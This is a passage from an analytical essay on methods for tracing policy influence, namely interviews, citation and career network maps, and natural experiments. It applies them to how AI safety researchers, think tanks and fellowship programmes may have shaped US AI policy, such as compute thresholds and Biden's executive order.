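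| Hindsight | Everybody | People and papers that became famous later look too important |
| Forgetting | Everybody | Routine contacts disappear and dramatic meetings remain |
| Absorbing an idea without its source | Officials and their advisers | Research looks too unimportant |

Dür quotes a review of lobbying research in which groups claim impact and officials make "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Averaging the two accounts does not help, because either could be right. Statements against the speaker's interest are more useful, such as an advocate admitting that nobody read the memo, or an official admitting that an outsider wrote the paragraph. One organisation can also overstate its influence at one time and understate it at another. RAND had reason to overstate its part in the order before the critical press coverage of it, and to understate it afterwards.

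Hindsight is a particular risk in interviews about the 10^26 threshold. The threshold appeared as an example in brackets in Matheny's June 2023 testimony and is now in Californian law. A drafter who knows this may remember a hurried choice as a careful one. Dür notes that people unconsciously read current knowledge back into the past and make a story out of unconnected events.

The last error in the table is the hardest to correct. In the 1970s the policy scholar Carol Weiss argued that research often affects policy through "enlightenment", gradually changing what officials take for granted without any one study settling a decision. By 2023 a White House aide might have thought it obvious that governments should measure computing power, after hearing the idea in briefings from people who had read OpenAI's 2018 analysis. If an interviewer asked which research had influenced the order, the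 aide could honestly answer "none", or name the colleague who had last mentioned the idea. Researchers who rely on interviews will therefore tend to credit people with influence that ideas had. They could recover some of the history by asking when the aide first thought of computing power as something to regulate, and checking the answer against old memos.

### Measuring influence by reputation

Another approach is to survey many people about which groups are influential. Political scientists call the result attributed influence. Surveys are cheap, and the answers can reflect private lobbying as well as public campaigns. But they measure beliefs about influence, and Dür found that these depend on who is answering. In surveys about EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that they had little influence and business had a lot, while business lobbyists complained of the opposite.

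Outside experts have less to gain, but they may generalise from a few famous cases or repeat common assumptions, such as the belief that big companies get their way. Dür cites an American project on 98 policy issues in which a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success, and business did only slightly better than other groups. The same caution applies to the AI safety field's reputation for outsized influence, since many of the people who repeat it have read the same few news stories.

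Preference attainment avoids opinions about influence by comparing what a group wanted with what it got. In one version, which researchers applied to 15 European Commission proposals, the score for a group lobbying its national ministry is:

influence = distance from the group's ideal to the ministry's first position − distance from the group's ideal to the final position

Suppose a company wants a threshold of 10^26, the ministry starts at 10^24 and the final position is 10^25. The company's distance from the ministry's position falls from two powers of ten to one, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1. That score is too high if the ministry moved for some other reason, as it may have. If the ministry had instead expected the company to object and started at 10^25, the company would score 0 despite having had the same effect. A group can also score 0 when it has prevented a worse result by cancelling out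 a rival's lobbying.

Dür concludes that preference attainment probably overstates influence and that process tracing probably understates it, because analysts mistake a missing record for a lack of influence. He recommends combining methods. In one existing procedure, the analyst asks a group about its own influence, asks the other main participants about it, and then checks both answers by process tracing. Dür leaves open what to do when the results conflict. For a single clause, a dated draft should normally count for more than a reputation for influence, and if the two conflict, the analyst at least knows which conversation to ask about next.

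### Giving officials research and watching what happens

Experiments avoid most of the problems with testimony because the researcher randomly assigns who receives the information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with Brazilian local governments.

In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their area. The researchers gave the officials lottery tickets, which they could spend to learn the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they moved their estimates towards the study's result. They gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory would suggest, and about a quarter did not change their estimates. The experiment measured beliefs only minutes after the officials saw the evidence, and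 some officials may have wanted to please the researchers.

The other experiment measured effects on policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

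Interviews would also have missed how many mayors were using reminders because of the session. About 334 mayors attended. If their municipalities would otherwise have used reminders at the control group's rate, about 140 of them were using reminders by the time of the survey, but only about 34 of those were doing so because their mayors had attended. These figures are rough because the mayors who attended were younger and better educated than those who did not. All 140 mayors could truthfully have told an interviewer that they had attended, found the research convincing and now sent reminders. Asking when they started would rule out those who sent reminders before the session, but many of the others could not know whether they would have started anyway. The experiment can estimate how many mayors the session caused to use reminders without identifying which ones.

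Tax officials' beliefs about reminders also became more accurate when their mayor had attended. Some of these officials may not have known where the information came from, which is a small example of what Weiss described.

The experiment doesn't separate the influence of ideas from that of people and institutions. The mayors heard about the research from an experienced local presenter, at a convention run by an organisation they trusted, with the names of Columbia and Harvard attached. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked as well, and that the results might differ if the source were, for example, a local think tank. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, unlike most AI regulation.

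An experiment on AI policy comes closer to isolating the effect of the message. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man whom facial recognition had misidentified. Others gave expert information, and a third group only described the think tank. According to a summary that The Living Library republished, stories raised engagement by 30% over the plain description, and expert information did about as well as stories. Because the same think tank was behind every email, its name cannot explain the difference. But engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment measured attention, not votes. To measure what the think tank's name contributed, the researchers would have had to send the same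 text from different organisations.

### What AI policymakers have told researchers

Few published studies since 2024 have interviewed AI policymakers about influence, and their samples are small. The closest to the subject is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, which draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 about how companies influence American AI policy. Only two were with people from government, one serving and one former congressional staffer. The others were mostly with academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

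Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 of 17 interviews), and direct advocacy (13). Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, which would mean that institutions exert some of their influence through research. Wei, who conducted the interviews, had shown interviewees a list of possible mechanisms, so the counts partly reflect which ones they recognized and are not a ranking of what mattered. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which might have made some people less forthcoming about think tanks.

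One interviewee at an EU think tank described companies trying to raise the AI Act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. If that is right, the push to lower the threshold to 10^25 probably came from someone other than the companies. The account is second-hand, though, and a negotiator would be a better source.

For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed people closer to a policy decision. They chose nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council from public membership records, and interviewed five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. Members described limits that the official documents rarely recorded. One had expected that "there's probably not going to be legislative action on this", which helps to explain why the state relied on an executive order. Another said the council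 had set the pace of some commitments according to what agencies could staff.

The members disagreed about companies. One described the industry as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the large AI developers had "enormous influence". The main findings concern legal authority and staff capacity, and do not rank research against personal advisers or outside organisations. They do suggest that a government may adopt a proposal because it fits an existing office, and an analyst should test this explanation too. Biden's order required companies to send reports, which is far easier to administer than the licences that some advocates wanted.

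*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) drew on interviews with 66 experts, some in government, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) drew on interviews with AI policy experts, most based in the United States. In both cases the researchers wanted comments on their own work. Interviews like these can spread the ideas they test, because an official who comments on a proposal may later remember it as common knowledge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed about 500 local politicians in 2022 and again in 2023. It can show how attitudes differed before and after ChatGPT's release, but not who changed them.

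For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) also interviewed 17 experts from within the AI safety field, some of whom thought it had been wrong to neglect policy. Several criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, but nobody from it was available to reply. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate recalls that most of the AI governance people they consulted had never spoken to a congressional staffer. People without that contact can say what they proposed, but they know little at first hand about how Congress received it.

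None of these studies tried to trace a particular clause to its source. Doing that for section 4.2 is getting harder, because Biden signed the order more than three years ago. Researchers could still interview the drafters, promise to keep the transcripts sealed, and then compare them with the White House records that start to become available in 2030. For laws still in progress, they could interview the same officials before and after the decision to see how much each account changed once they knew the result.

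## Mapping citations and careers

Interviews are slow and depend on memory, whereas citations and job histories are already written down, and software can collect millions of them. Analysts use citations to link research papers to policy documents, which mainly provides evidence about ideas, and job histories to link people to organisations.

### From papers to policy documents

Many citation maps start from Overton, an index of policy documents. *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026), written by Overton's founder and two colleagues, puts the index at more than 21 million documents. Overton's software looks for text that resembles a reference, picks out the title, source and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Each match links a policy document to a paper.

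Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. Citations also take years to build up. By mid-2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 and 0.8% of those from 2019. *Frontier AI Regulation* came out less than four months before Biden signed his order, so a citation map drawn that autumn would have shown almost no links to the paper even if every drafter had read it.

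Overton also counts think-tank reports as policy documents. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* that 31.0% of think-tank documents cite at least one scholarly work, compared with 4.7% of government documents. On their figures, think tanks produce 6% of the documents in the index but about a quarter of those that cite research. A paper "cited in policy" may therefore have been cited only by a think tank, perhaps one with the same funder as the paper. An analyst studying influence on laws should count government documents separately.

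Main-path analysis reduces a large citation map to a short history. The analyst counts how many complete chains, from the oldest works to the newest, pass through each link, then follows the links with the highest counts. Suppose a review cites two early papers, and a technical paper cites only the later of the two. Two government reports cite the review, and one of them also cites the technical paper. Five chains run from an early paper to a government report, and four of them pass through the review, so the main path does too. But the review may have added nothing of its own, and the officials may have taken everything they needed from the technical paper. The method favours works with many references and many citations, whether or not they contributed an idea.

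Text matching can find unacknowledged borrowing. In a simple version, software splits two texts into short overlapping runs of words and looks for runs that appear in both, ignoring stock legal phrases. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes a common use, which is to collect interest groups' model bills and search legislation for the same language. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) proposes a measure that could help trace seemingly different bills to one policy idea and the interest behind it.

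School policy provides a recent AI example. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They found that 78% of the documents cited the non-profit TeachAI and that some reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. Matching text alone does not show who copied whom, so the analyst also needs to know when each document was written.

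Text matching misses ideas that officials put into their own words. *DOCKET* (2026), which tests AI tools for commenting on proposed US rules, includes a sample of 1,000 cases in which a public comment is compared with the proposed and final versions of a provision. A language model classified the final rule as adopting new phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of cases, and as addressing the comment's concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. Direct borrowing was more common in provisions that the agency added after the proposal (26.0%) than in those it amended (10.8%). Even where the final rule used a comment's phrasing, several commenters may have suggested the same words.

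### Use, ritual and criticism

A citation shows that one document mentions another, but the writer may have relied on the source, mentioned it as a formality or rejected it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text roughly two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court. A citation map would show the same link whether the agency rewrote a rule in response to a comment or dismissed it.

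Reading the sentence around each citation helps distinguish explicit adoption from mere reference. Memon and colleagues defined explicit adoption as a state taking a text, a named model or a recommendation from another state and acknowledging it. Wisconsin, for example, presents some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington. The researchers could examine citations this way because they had only 61 between states, whereas Overton's snapshot contained nearly 24 million scholarly references.

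Citation counts also favour organisations that argue in writing. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations or requests for information. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length. This doesn't show that businesses had less influence, because they can also lobby officials in person. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Analysts should remove self-citations before treating citations as recognition by others.

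### Influence without a citation

A lack of citations does not show that research had no influence, because executive orders and statutes rarely cite research. Biden's order refers to laws, earlier orders and government frameworks but not to research papers, so a citation map would not connect it to *Frontier AI Regulation* or to RAND's testimony. Murat and colleagues found that scholarly references were rarest in documents on legal topics, and they point out that officials may consult research without citing it in the final text.

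Some documents circulate on condition that nobody cites them. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, on 19 April 2023, the day Matheny testified to the Senate. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because it was not yet final. The proposal may well have been the unsigned licensing memo that overlaps with his and Matheny's testimonies. If so, a document that was probably important could not have appeared on any citation map at the time.

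Databases also miss much of what AI safety researchers write. Fang and colleagues could match only papers with a DOI, a permanent identifier that many reports and blog posts lack. In the comments to regulators that Tran and colleagues studied, 41.9% of citations to research articles were to preprints, which researchers post before peer review. A map limited to journal articles would leave out much of the research cited in those comments.

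An analyst can identify some influence by following citations from a law to a think-tank report, and from the report to a paper. If the law cites nothing, the analyst has to establish its link to the report through process tracing or an interview.

### Maps of AI safety research

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI safety papers government documents cite. Existing maps mostly describe the research itself, and their size depends heavily on what they include. ETO's *AI safety*, a dataset from an observatory that CSET runs, contains 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) found only 585 worldwide in those years, because it covers just three leading machine-learning conferences and uses a narrower definition.

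ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated in 2024 that the average AI safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. These citations by other researchers do not show that any official was interested.

The conference count is more useful for separating ideas from institutions, because it also records who paid. Safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Across all years, Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in ten. But the share of safety papers connected to a known safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Most of the growth came from people outside the field's institutions. Some of them may have taken up the subject because those institutions had made it respectable, which would not show up in acknowledgements.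 The conferences are also a poor place to look for the origins of a law, since only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance.

Shared vocabulary is another way to map ideas. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) linked terms that appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed papers and found four clusters. The largest concerns people and society, with terms such as trust, accountability and safety assurance. The paper treats AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering. If that is right, an official who uses the term "safety assurance" might have learned it from aviation or medicine, so shared terms are weak evidence of influence.

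*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyses co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that often disagree about which harms matter most. In this sample, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. A few people who work in both fields could therefore be responsible for most of the exchange of ideas between them, or their joint papers might go unread in both.

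### Turning careers into a network

Career maps start from a table of people and the organisations they have belonged to. Network analysts call this a two-mode network, because it has two kinds of member and every link joins one kind to the other. A small part of the American case looks like this:

| Person | CSET | White House | RAND | Horizon | Senate office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advisory board | |
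| Ben Buchanan | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Jeff Alstott | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Yes | | | Yes | |
| A Horizon fellow | | | | Yes | Yes |

Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that places technology specialists in government, after working at CSET.

The analyst then projects the table onto people by linking any two who share an organisation. Matheny and Buchanan share CSET and the White House, so their link has a weight of two. Alstott and Zwetsloot share no organisation, so they have no link. The analyst can also project the table onto organisations, linking any two that share people. CSET and the White House then have a link with a weight of two, because Matheny and Buchanan belonged to both.

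Projection creates many ties between people who may have no real connection. An organisation with 1,000 staff produces 499,500 pairs, most of which are people who have never met, so analysts often give less weight to ties from large organisations.

Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other people, the analyst finds the shortest chains of links and works out what fraction of them pass through the person, then adds up the fractions. In this network, three pairs have no direct link:

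- Alstott can reach Zwetsloot through Matheny or Buchanan, so each gets 1/2.
- Alstott can reach the fellow in two steps only through Matheny, who gets 1.
- Buchanan can reach the fellow through Matheny or Zwetsloot, so each gets 1/2.

Matheny's score of 2, which makes him look like the centre of the network, depends on counting his seat on Horizon's advisory board. An analyst might reasonably count only jobs.

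| Person | Betweenness with the advisory seat | Betweenness without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny | 2 | 1 |
| Buchanan | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zwetsloot | 0.5 | 3 |
| Alstott | 0 | 0 |
| Horizon fellow | 0 | 0 |

Without the seat, everyone has to go through Zwetsloot, who moves to the top, to reach the fellow. A larger network would be less sensitive to one entry, but the choice of which affiliations to count would still matter. A high score also shows only that information could have passed through someone, not that it did.

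### From CSET to the White House and Congress

Links in such a map can represent very different arrangements. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits, which typically keep paying them. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny used the act to hire Buchanan. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had helped to build the centre that employed Buchanan, but taxpayers paid his salary and benefits while he worked at the White House.

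Horizon pays its fellows itself. They spend one or two years in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank, and most have a background in AI or biotechnology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. By October 2023, Politico reported, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators leading on AI legislation with then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI.

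Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the White House, and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Many fellows later got permanent government jobs. In 2023 Good Ventures, another organisation run by Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million.

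Critics think that funders' preferences enter government this way. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Ted Cruz wrote in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people". The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that experts backed by Open Philanthropy would promote licences that protected OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. However, he told Politico that any returns would go to philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to his charity.

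The critics can point to particular cases. In its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credits her with work "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favour. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to make American chip companies serve American customers first. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

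Defenders reply that the government hired people for expertise they already had. Buchanan noted that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what each fellow does. Senate offices told Politico that senior staff supervised the fellows and senators made the decisions. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, and hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

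Both accounts could be true, since an office can hire someone for their knowledge and also pick up their priorities. There is fairly good evidence that funders influenced selection in the early days. Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot said a year later that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

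There is much less evidence of what fellows changed once in office. Some hardly worked on AI law. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Counting fellows therefore exaggerates how many could have affected AI legislation.

### Shared views or persuasion

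When two connected people agree, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have connected because they already agreed, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difficulty of telling these apart with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, or they may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and thrill-seekers are more likely to jump.

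Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unobserved trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, data on ties and behaviour alone cannot reveal how much one friend influenced the other. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's hidden traits.
2. Because friends tend to be alike, Joey's traits are evidence about Ian's.
3. Ian's traits affect what Ian does next.

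Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Ian never notices what Joey does.

The same thing can happen with congressional offices. Suppose 50 out of 100 offices are already worried about advanced AI. Worried offices have an 80% chance of backing a licensing bill and the others have a 20% chance, whoever works there. Twenty offices take a fellow, and 18 of those were already worried, because worried offices are keener to have one. On average, 74% of the offices with fellows will back the bill, compared with 44% of those without, even though the fellows have no effect.

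Even if views seem to move in one direction, from think tanks to government, that doesn't show that think tanks influenced government. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and still found that one person's behaviour could predict another's better than the other way round. Some researchers had argued that such a difference must be due to influence.

Analysts can also underestimate personal influence. Suppose security specialists mostly talk to one another, and support for chip controls spreads among them by conversation. Their training will then predict their views, even if it gave them no reason to favour controls. An analyst might wrongly conclude that anyone with that training would have supported controls whoever they talked to.

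*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that people with ties to one another may also agree because they often share an environment. The release of ChatGPT alarmed think-tank staff and officials at about the same time, so their views could have changed together without either group persuading the other.

Citations have the same weakness, because policymakers can choose research that supports what they already think. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that 6.70% of the papers cited in US policy were cited by both political sides, compared with the 14.08% expected if partisanship made no difference to who cited what. A committee that cites a paper on AI risk may have looked for it after deciding to act.

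### What would make the maps more informative

Shalizi and Thomas say that an analyst can measure influence if they can observe either the hidden traits that affect behaviour or those that affect who forms ties. In the invented example, an analyst who knew which offices had been worried beforehand could compare those offices only with each other. Worried offices would back the bill 80% of the time with or without a fellow, so the apparent effect would vanish. For real offices, earlier votes, letters and speeches would partly show how worried they had been. Horizon's records of which offices asked for a fellow, and why, would help explain how the ties formed.

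Before he joined the government, Buchanan argued that computing power was central to the competition over AI, and both critics and defenders can accept that. They disagree about whether his new colleagues already thought so. White House papers from before he arrived would therefore be better evidence than anything he had published. If those papers already proposed broad limits on AI chips, the administration probably hired him to carry out a policy it wanted. If the proposal first appeared in a paper he wrote some months after he arrived, the critics would have a stronger case.

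Adding dates also removes ties that could not have mattered. An undated map links two people who worked at RAND ten years apart, though they may never have spoken. Horizon began in 2022, after Matheny and Buchanan had entered the White House, so it cannot have helped either of them get there.

The most useful comparison would be with similar offices that had no such staff, especially offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. Shalizi and Thomas mention a related method, which uses a tie that forms for the same reasons but could not carry the influence being studied. Horizon has also placed fellows who work on biosecurity or space. If offices with those fellows supported AI licensing as often as offices with AI fellows did, advice from the AI fellows would be unlikely to explain the support. If 74% of offices with an AI fellow supported licensing, compared with 65% of offices with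 another kind of fellow and 44% of offices with none, AI advice could plausibly explain at most about 9 points of the 30-point gap between the first and last groups. This assumes that the offices were otherwise alike and that the other fellows stayed out of AI policy.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would have few offices to work with. If 11 of the 15 congressional offices that the Washington Examiner counted had backed a bill, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to about 90%. An analyst would probably learn more from one office's successive drafts.

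## Natural experiments that remove one channel

When causes usually occur together, Fearon advised looking for cases in which one is present without the others. Wars, deaths and closures sometimes create such cases. If an outside event removes people from some research groups but leaves their buildings and published work in place, a change in those groups' output is evidence of what the people contributed. Economists call this a natural experiment. It works only if the reasons the event affected those groups are unrelated to how they would have performed without it.

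Output may already have been rising or falling before the event, so comparing output before and after is not enough. Suppose a field that loses its leading scientist goes from 10 papers a year to 12, while a similar field that loses nobody goes from 10 to 15. The first field published about three fewer papers a year than it would have without the loss, even though its output grew. This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two fields would otherwise have grown by the same amount.

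### Scientists dismissed and buildings bombed

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the loss of scientists and the loss of facilities affected science departments' output until 1980.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies) and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage. Waldinger attributes this to their importance in attracting other successful scientists, so later recruits are part of what an outstanding person contributes to an institution.

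The bombing is a poor test of what institutions contribute, because a bombed university kept its name, legal status and claim on public money. The comparison mainly shows that scientists were harder to replace than premises. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) note in *The returns to physical capital* that basic laboratory equipment is readily available to buy, which is consistent with the bombed universities' recovery. An AI safety team that lost access to a company's unreleased models could not buy a replacement.

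The government dismissed scientists because of their ancestry or politics, which makes the dismissals more useful as an experiment than ordinary resignations. But the losses were very uneven. Göttingen, then a world centre of mathematics, lost many of its leading mathematicians, while some departments elsewhere lost nobody. The scientists also took their contacts and unfinished ideas with them, often to Britain or the United States. The estimates therefore describe the loss to German departments, which was partly a gain for other countries.

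### When a leading scientist dies

A death removes one person and leaves that person's papers, university and colleagues in place. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. Productive scientists tend to seek one another out, so an eminent scientist's coauthors would probably do well even if they learned nothing from the collaboration. A sudden death avoids this problem because it ends the collaboration for reasons unrelated to the coauthors' work.

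The study matched each coauthor with a similar scientist whose star collaborator was still alive. After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall took several years to appear, according to an MIT summary of an early version, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008).

The coauthors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, did not suffer most, which they should have if the stars had mainly helped their coauthors get money. The fall was larger among coauthors who worked on similar topics, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that these coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Everyone could still read what the star had published, but the star would produce nothing new. The loss is hard to assign to one channel because the person contributed a supply of ideas.

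*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the death of a star scientist affects others in the field, including those who weren't coauthors. It covers 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compares 3,076 of their narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields of living stars. Software grouped the papers by subject, regardless of who had cited or worked with whom, so the comparison included people with no connection to the star.

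After star scientists died, papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish confidently from zero. The effects grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by non-collaborators fully offset the decline among collaborators.

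Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central topics but drew on different earlier research, and much of what they added was important. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

The stars had not excluded outsiders through formal power. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. After a star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% where the star's work was highly cited and by about 4% where it was less cited. This comparison is only a correlation, because the fields of highly cited stars may have differed in other ways.

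An evaluator who interviewed only a star scientist's collaborators would hear about a large and real loss, but would miss the outsiders for whom the death had made room. The star's counterfactual impact on the field was much smaller than their impact on their own circle. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety differs from the life sciences in having far fewer independent groups and one dominant funder. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a field must shrink when a leading figure leaves it.

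### Ideas released without their inventors

In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used the American seizure of German patents during the First World War to study what happens when ideas become available without the people who came up with them. Before the war, German firms dominated the American market for synthetic chemicals and held many of the US patents. In 1917 Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents, and a year later it confiscated them. From 1919 the government's agent licensed 727 of these chemical patents to American firms, while the inventors and their know-how remained in Germany.

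"Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act" divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow categories, of which 336 included at least one licensed patent, and counted patents granted between 1875 and 1939. After the licensing, American inventors produced about 20% more patents in the 336 categories, relative to the others. New tariffs and better scientific training also helped American chemistry, but they helped every category, so they should not explain the difference.

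American firms chose which patents to license, and may have chosen areas that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using every patent available for licensing, and found a slightly smaller effect. They also checked French inventors, who could not get licences under the American law, and found no increase in their patents.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. American firms had already been free to read the patents, but the texts left a lot out. The German company BASF had withheld critical details of its process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce it. In a court test in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent. At the chemical company Du Pont, the company's own licences had about four times as much effect as other firms' licences, which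 suggests that firms learned mostly by making the chemicals themselves.

So ideas did spread without their inventors, but slowly, and with the help of firms that could afford years of practice. Some AI safety ideas need much less help. For example, a legislative drafter can copy a compute threshold in seconds. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is more like industrial chemistry, because much of the skill isn't in the published method. That may be why Britain's AI taskforce hired and consulted people who had worked on such tests instead of relying on their papers.

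### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It was an early center for research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and later on AI safety and governance. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. The closure appears at first to be a useful natural experiment, because it removed an institution while its ideas and people remained.

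FHI closed in April 2024, but most of the loss had already happened by then. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, reports that FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 its parent faculty, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring or raising money. A forum user, barkbellowroar, recalls that most of the staff left during this freeze, many of them together. Comparing the two years before April 2024 with the two years after would therefore show little change.

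The largest group, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Its research continued. Markus Anderljung of the new centre was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Jade Leung, an early member of the Oxford group, later joined the British taskforce. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute claimed that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits now pursue topics that once struggled to survive in a single philosophy department. The institute is not a neutral judge of its own legacy, but its claim is easy to confirm for AI governance.

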